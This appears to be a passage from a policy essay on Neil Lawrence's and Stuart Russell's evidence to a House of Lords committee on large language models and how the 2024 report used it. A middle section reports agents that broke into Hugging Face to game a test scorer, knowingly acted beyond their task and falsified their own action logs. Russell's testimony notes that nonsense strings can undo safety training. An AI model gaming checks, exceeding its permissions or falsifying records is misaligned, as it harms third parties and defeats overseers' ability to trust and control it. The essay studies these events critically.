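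Lawrence ended his letter by warning about "simplistic narratives." He was complaining about the quality of the debate and what it might lead ministers to neglect. He didn't say that disaster was impossible or estimate how likely it was. The word "simplistic" allows for a better version of the argument, but nothing else in the letter suggests that he had one in mind.

He was blunter in the Koetsier interview, where he said the people promoting AGI were in some ways among the most intelligent on the planet and in others among the stupidest. He thought they misled governments about what to do and took influence away from the teachers, medical professionals and lawyers on whom society depends. But he also called LLMs "utterly transformational" and said machine intelligence could undermine society if people used it badly. The summary of Futures Podcast's *Why Machines Can't Replace Us w/ Neil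 Lawrence* (2024) similarly emphasises technologies that put efficiency and scale ahead of ethics.

His views since then are harder to determine. In June 2025 BBC Radio 4's *Neil Lawrence on taking down the 'digital oligarchy'* presented him as an optimist, in contrast to talk of robots taking over. A conference page, *Neil Lawrence*, lists a discussion with him in May 2026 called "Will Machines Take Over, and Might that Actually be for the Better?" The Health Foundation's *Should we worry about AI in health care?* (2026) featured him in September discussing "doomsday headlines". Producers and organisers choose titles like these to attract an audience. The titles show that people still go to Lawrence for a calmer view, but not whether he has changed his mind about existential risk.

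### Stuart Russell's case

On 19 September, a week after Lawrence appeared, the Berkeley computer science professor Stuart Russell gave the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee a case for taking existential risk seriously. Russell did not think the LLMs of 2023 were about to take over, and he largely agreed with Blunsom that they posed a limited risk. He called them a piece of a puzzle and said the biggest missing piece was long-term planning in the real world.

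Russell's example was AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which could look 60 to 80 moves ahead. A robot that sends its motors a command every millisecond would use up that many steps in less than a tenth of a second. People handle this by planning at several levels. They decide to attend a committee meeting, and only later decide which foot to move first. Many research groups were trying to fix gaps like this in machines' abilities. Some of Russell's colleagues thought the world might have as little as five years to prepare, and he couldn't say with any certainty that it had more than 20.

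In Russell's account, the danger is a system that can plan well but has the wrong objective. Its developers leave something they care about out of its goal and discover the omission too late. If the system can also overcome human resistance, it might pursue the goal at our expense, for example by changing the temperature of the planet to suit itself. It needs neither malice nor universal intelligence to do this. Russell said people were creating systems more powerful than themselves and expecting to have power over them for ever.

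Russell described another route to disaster, one without a master planner. Simple learning algorithms that set prices in a competitive market can learn to keep them far above cost without communicating. AI systems that talk to hundreds of millions of people might shift public opinion, also without a plan, until Western countries and China went to war without knowing why. Lawrence made a similar point about recommendation systems and echo chambers, but his remedy was a better business model, whereas Russell wanted developers to show that a system was safe before they released it.

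Russell had little confidence in the existing methods. Trainers in effect say "Bad dog" to a model until it stops answering forbidden questions, but his group and others had found that a string of unintelligible text, or an invisibly altered picture of the Eiffel Tower, could undo that training. He wanted AI developers to meet the same requirement as designers of nuclear plants, who must demonstrate a very low failure rate to a regulator before the plant is built. He doubted that any developer could guarantee that a model would not copy itself. At Q27 he proposed "red lines", which included self-copying and breaking into another computer system. A model that crossed one in testing would be disqualified, and one that did so after release would be recalled immediately.

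The comparison with nuclear power is imperfect, because engineers understand reactors well enough to estimate how often they will fail, and nobody has a comparable theory of LLMs. A demand for proof might therefore amount to a ban, which Russell might well accept. His argument that a bad objective could lead to extinction also depends on a series of possible steps, the hardest of which is overcoming organised human resistance. Blunsom saw no strong existential risk from LLMs, certainly none that called for a national response on the scale of those to nuclear proliferation or climate change. Still, Lawrence's remark about universal intelligence does not rebut either of the ways Russell thought AI could lead to disaster.

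### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

Some of what Russell described has since happened. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR, which evaluates advanced AI systems, gives an outside account of the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of its staff and a colleague from another research group spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation.

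They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with each other, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 of these joined the attack. Many had mistakenly been set impossible tasks and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the automated scorer worked. Their reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the group.

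The effort lasted for days. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, and others passed parts of them on. Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chances to get information for the rest. This is close to the layered planning that Russell had called the biggest missing piece, though he was talking about the physical world and the agents were working in software. They also crossed one of his red lines, and because they did it in testing, his rule would have disqualified the models.

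Lawrence's claim about universal intelligence could be entirely true of these agents, but that would not have protected Hugging Face from the attack. The evidence gives more support to his argument about trust. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions. The cases it found were small tests in which the aim was to fool the scorer, not people. But a check that depends on a log is of little use if the system being checked can edit the log, and the agents had no reputation to lose. A rule keeping people in charge of consequential decisions would not have stopped the attack, though, because nobody had delegated the decision to attack.

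METR's findings are limited because its investigators had to rely heavily on often unreliable AI tools to get through more than a thousand very long transcripts. They also did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. It probably was, since The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had separately documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies, and that Anthropic had also reported agents escaping from test environments to cheat on tasks.

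There is now good evidence for Russell's basic mechanism, in which capable systems can pursue their immediate goal by means that nobody approved. The evidence for a risk of extinction is much weaker, since these agents were trying to get a test score and showed no sign of pursuing a larger goal. A threat to human life would also require systems that people could no longer shut out. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, but OpenAI says they went on to compromise more of its own infrastructure.

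## How did the committee's 2024 report use his evidence?

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee named Lawrence in four of the 259 paragraphs of its 2024 report, and once more in a footnote. All five references are to his answer at Q3. The appendix of witnesses also lists him, but the executive summary and the list of recommendations don't name any individual witnesses.

| Place in the report | What the committee took from Lawrence | Recommendation nearby |
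|---|---|---|
| Paragraph 6 | Governments have a rare moment of "steerage" | None; it introduces the problem of balancing innovation and risk |
| Paragraph 36 | Open-source software helped Google compete with Microsoft, and big companies now want closed systems | Make market competition an explicit policy objective (41) |
| Footnote 63, to paragraph 43 | He was among those worried about regulatory capture | Safeguards in the department and regulators (49) |
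| Paragraph 46 | There is "a very serious danger of regulatory capture" | The same safeguards (49) |
| Paragraph 157 | Mass use can cause social harms that nobody foresaw, as with social media | Work on societal risks by the AI Safety Institute (162) |

### What the five references supported

The committee adopted only one word of Lawrence's, "steerage". Paragraph 6 stays close to his meaning, since it concerns the kinds of company that governments allow to flourish. In the next paragraph, members wrote that getting this steerage right would be difficult, but there they were discussing when to regulate. They gave the example of the Red Flag Act of 1865, which required someone to carry a red flag in front of early motor cars. Their opposite example was the seat belt, which dates from 1885 but was not compulsory for British drivers until 1983.

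On competition, the committee quoted two sentences from Lawrence about Google, Microsoft and closed ecosystems. The recommendation drew more on Ben Brooks of Stability AI, whom the committee cited one paragraph earlier. Brooks had asked the government to make "open innovation and competition in AI an explicit policy objective". The committee asked for market competition to become "an explicit policy objective" but left out open innovation, and added that this did not mean backing open models at the expense of closed ones. It also wanted the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) to keep the market under close review. The CMA had already concluded that a healthy market needed both open and closed models at the frontier. Lawrence's historical account supported the committee's argument, but the recommendation would probably have read the same without it.

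The passage on regulatory capture is less fair to him. At Q3 Lawrence was talking about closed ecosystems, but the committee placed his warning between two others. Andreessen Horowitz, an American venture capital firm, feared that "speculative claims of AI risk" would help large companies form a government-protected cartel. The Open Markets Institute thought that incumbents might distract policymakers with "far-off, improbable risks". Anyone reading the three together would assume that Lawrence was also accusing companies of exploiting fears of catastrophe, and he may well have believed that they were.

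Some of the witnesses who agreed with him also had interests at stake. Andreessen Horowitz makes money when new companies succeed, and OpenUK, which the committee cited in the same footnote as Lawrence, exists to promote open technology. These interests don't make them wrong, and large developers of closed models have opposing interests.

The committee concluded that the risk of capture was "real and growing". It suggested measuring how new policies affect competition, having people challenge policies as an adversary would, training officials, and consulting on proposed technical standards. Lawrence had proposed none of these at Q3. The suggestion to train officials comes closest to his later complaint about government's capacity to absorb expertise, but on that subject the committee cited Ian Hogarth and Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser.

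The last reference is in a section on bias and discrimination, where it doesn't quite fit because Lawrence had been talking about echo chambers. The committee's recommendations there include creating a register of societal risks and using market incentives to encourage ethical development. It suggested government procurement and accredited standards as incentives, but left out the choice between advertising and subscriptions, which Lawrence had thought very important.

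### What the committee left out

The committee also left out his remark about "autocracy by the back door", his discussion of trust, his idea of a human analogue machine and all his criticism of the Frontier AI Taskforce. We shouldn't read too much into this, because the committee had a lot of evidence to fit in and it would have been hard to turn a single sentence about autocracy into advice for a minister.

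In its chapter on copyright, the committee cited Brooks's answer at Q4 but not Lawrence's, although Lawrence had spoken directly about the difference between reading and copying. Hayleigh Bosher, an intellectual-property scholar at Brunel University, told members that it was misleading to compare an LLM to a person reading a book, because the developer's purpose is commercial. The committee sided with rightsholders and called it unfair for companies to use their work commercially without permission or payment. It did not mention in that chapter Lawrence's other worry, that the public might lose access to a model built from its own culture.

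### The AI Council papers

Lawrence's work also reached the committee through the AI Council. Three of the report's footnotes cite two council papers hosted on the website of a Cambridge machine-learning group. The committee credited the papers to the council without mentioning Lawrence, but the group's *AI Council* page lists both, alongside his evidence to the Lords, among work with "a substantial Cambridge contribution".

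The first paper, the AI Council's *The UK Large Language Models opportunity*, is a draft memo from December 2022. The council wanted the government to build "national and sovereign capability" in LLMs, and warned that the government otherwise risked "handing the keys" to overseas companies. The memo names no individual authors, so Lawrence's contribution is unclear.

The committee cited the memo when it suggested that supporting new companies in areas such as education and healthcare could give good value for money. The council had wanted ministers to work with British-owned companies that specialise in applying AI. Council member Marc Warner ran one such company, Faculty. This was no secret, but it is a small example of the reliance on industry expertise that worried the committee.

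Lawrence's part in the second paper is much clearer. According to the AI Council's *The UK foundation models opportunity* (2023), he led the subgroup that produced it in April that year, working with Warner, Wendy Hall, Tabitha Goldstaub and Nick Jennings. An annex proposes an "AI proving ground" modelled on NACA, the American aeronautics committee founded in 1915 that later became part of NASA. NACA tested aircraft built by other organisations, and its test pilots worked closely with its engineers on problems that came up in use. The proving ground would do the same for AI models.

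The annex also calls for "technology steerage", five months before Lawrence used the word in the Lords. This suggests he wrote at least some of the annex, though colleagues pick up each other's phrases.

In paragraph 101, the committee described the proving ground as a place where researchers and practitioners could solve practical problems together. It then concluded that the government might offer high-end facilities for applying LLMs to "national priorities", a phrase that also appears in the annex. This is probably the clearest sign of Lawrence's work in the committee's conclusions, although he shares the credit with four other people.

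The committee borrowed the idea but left out its main purpose, which was testing. The subgroup wanted specialists to examine what models could and could not do before anyone deployed them. The taskforce and its successor, the AI Safety Institute, later did similar testing, with more emphasis on dangerous abilities. So Lawrence's disagreement with the taskforce was not about whether government should test models.

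Another citation is doubtful. Paragraph 99 describes a plan to commission a model from an outside developer and run it on secure government systems, and its footnote cites the April paper. The paper doesn't contain this plan, though it does suggest that the proving ground could test models commissioned from private industry.

The committee nevertheless preferred that plan to the alternatives. It thought that buying a finished model would give the government too little control over safety and data, and that the government was poorly suited to building one from scratch. Epoch, a research group, estimated that renting the computing power to train a model would cost $40–100 million, and building and maintaining the infrastructure $300–600 million. The committee recommended that the government explore the options for a sovereign model, meaning one under national control. Viscount Camrose, the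 minister for AI, saw the advantages in principle but wanted to wait for evidence.

By then Lawrence was associated with a more modest ambition for the UK. In October 2023 ai@cam (2023), a Cambridge University AI programme, published a policy brief that called it "unrealistic" for the UK to lead the world in developing foundation models, because of the money and computing power required. The brief recommended that the UK try to lead in using them instead. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy (2023) lists Lawrence on the brief with Diane Coyle and Gina Neff, but doesn't say who wrote which part. The brief doesn't contradict the committee's recommendation, since a country could commission one model for its public services without trying to lead the world, but it is hard to reconcile with the memo of December 2022.

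### Agreement or influence?

Comparing Lawrence with Hall helps show how much he influenced the committee's view of government strategy, because she made a similar criticism and the committee cited her for it. Minutes from the AI Council (2023) list both of them as members on 21 June 2023, about two weeks before the department announced that it had disbanded the council. This confirms that Lawrence stayed on the council until near the end.

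Hall told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 17 October that the government had "pivoted away to looking down the tunnel of safety and security risks". She thought the work was worthwhile but too narrow. Skills and industry's adoption of AI were slipping, she said, and Singapore had overtaken Britain for third place in an index of how ready countries were for AI. When Lord Lipsey raised the possibility of AI massacring the human race, she assured him it would not "in our lifetimes". She was more concerned about facial recognition, a mature technology that Britain had still not regulated.

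Hall wanted a new AI council to hold the government to its whole strategy, which she said no independent board was doing. She did not want the taskforce to take on a wider job. When the terms of the earlier council's members were ending, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had announced that it was setting up a wider group of expert advisers.

The committee cited Hall's "tunnel" remark in paragraph 74. It then concluded that the government was focusing too much on a narrow view of high-stakes safety, and asked ministers to return to the ambitions of the National AI Strategy and the White Paper. Hall had told members that the strategy was still relevant, so this recommendation is fairly clearly linked to her evidence. Lawrence had criticised the same shift in focus five weeks earlier, but the recommendation has no similar link to his evidence.

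Even Hall may have confirmed a view that members already held. Baroness Stowell, the chair, began by telling her that the committee was "very conscious of an apparent shift" towards safety. Baroness Harding had asked Hogarth about the taskforce's emphasis on risk at the first hearing, before Lawrence criticised it. Lawrence's answers might have strengthened these suspicions, but the record doesn't show that they did. He and Hall also aren't independent sources, since they had sat on the same council and worked on the same paper.

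### The verdict on existential risk

The committee did not cite Lawrence in its section on existential risk. He had given members nothing to cite on the subject, and his letter warning about "simplistic narratives" was not part of the inquiry's evidence. The committee relied partly on Stuart Russell, who took the risk seriously, and Phil Blunsom, who saw little such risk from LLMs. It cited researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute, who said that existing abilities were "meaningfully different" from those an existential threat would require. It also cited some surveys of people in the industry that put the chance of human-level AI by 2035 at 10%.

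The committee concluded from this that existential risks were almost certain not to materialise within three years and highly likely not to within ten. It also described the likelihood as a "remote chance". These terms match a scale used by British intelligence analysts, on which "highly likely" means roughly 80–90% and a "remote chance" is 5% or less. The committee didn't say it was using this scale, but if it was, its statements conflict, because an event that is 80–90% likely not to happen within ten years has a 10–20% chance of happening in that time.

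The executive summary goes further and calls concerns about existential risk "exaggerated". Members were more careful in the chapter itself, where they acknowledged that the matter still worried some experts, said they hoped the concern would decline, and accepted that the government had a duty to monitor every possibility. The evidence supports the claim that extinction was unlikely soon, but it doesn't establish that people were exaggerating, since someone can accept a low probability and still think the stakes justify a great deal of work.

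The committee was more cautious about catastrophic risk. It thought a catastrophe unlikely within three years but did not rule one out. Its examples were the release of a biological or chemical agent, much more destructive cyber tools and the failure of critical infrastructure. McLean told members that the more catastrophic versions of these risks, unlike pandemics, had no agreed warning signs. The committee asked the AI Safety Institute to make identifying such signs an immediate priority.

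The committee also recommended mandatory safety tests for "high-risk high-impact" models. Developers would have to share the results with the government, which would gain powers to suspend a release or order a recall if there was a credible threat to public safety. Members thought it naïve to rely on voluntary promises for long. They pointed out that a company's leaders could change quickly, as in the turmoil at OpenAI, and that Britain had no testing agreements with Chinese firms.

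Wanting these tests is consistent with doubting that AI will cause extinction, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous enough to justify them. But the committee also worried about models that could plan and carry out tasks on their own, and tests for that ability would be useful against existential risk too.

Russell's influence on the safety recommendations is easier to see than Lawrence's. Russell had complained that developers were trying to make AI systems safe after building them, instead of building safe systems from the start. The committee asked the institute to encourage systems that were "safe by design", in place of "retrospective guardrails". To protect competition, it also said that the tests must not create undue barriers, particularly for providers of open models.

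### What happened afterwards

The *Government response to the Committee's report 'Large language models and generative AI'* came out on 2 May 2024. Three weeks later the Prime Minister called a general election, which his party lost. When the Lords debated the report on 21 November, the new Labour government had to explain what would happen next.

Stowell opened the debate, according to Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024). She was pleased that the government had adopted some of the committee's ideas about a risk register, and that the department had published the conflicts of interest of senior figures. She was less happy about competition, saying that the AI market was consolidating, and asked for any safety tests to cover only the largest and riskiest models. Both Stowell and the next speaker, Lord Knight, cited evidence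 from Stability AI on the dangers of concentration.

Stowell also objected to the technology secretary's idea that governments should treat large technology companies like nation states. She asked whether private companies should be on an equal footing with elected governments. Her objection was close to Lawrence's worry about autocracy, though she had long had her own concerns about corporate power.

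Stowell thought the greatest danger was failing to seize AI's opportunities. Knight agreed that the government needed a more positive vision, and he supported exploring a sovereign model for public services. But he also said that AI could pose an extinction risk and should therefore be regulated.

Policy since then has only partly followed the committee. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act became law in May 2024 and gave the CMA the powers it later used over Google's search business. In January 2025, however, ministers replaced the CMA's chair with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business, while pressing regulators to do more for economic growth. The appointment shows why the committee wanted safeguards against regulatory capture, though it doesn't prove that capture has occurred.

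In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, although the committee had asked for its work to include societal risks. The government's wider strategy did shift towards opportunity. Its January 2025 action plan concentrated on growth, computing power and the use of AI in public services.

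The government also set aside up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit to support British companies, which is different from commissioning a model for the state's own use. Mandatory testing made less progress. Labour had promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025, and the institute still needed developers' cooperation to test models before release.
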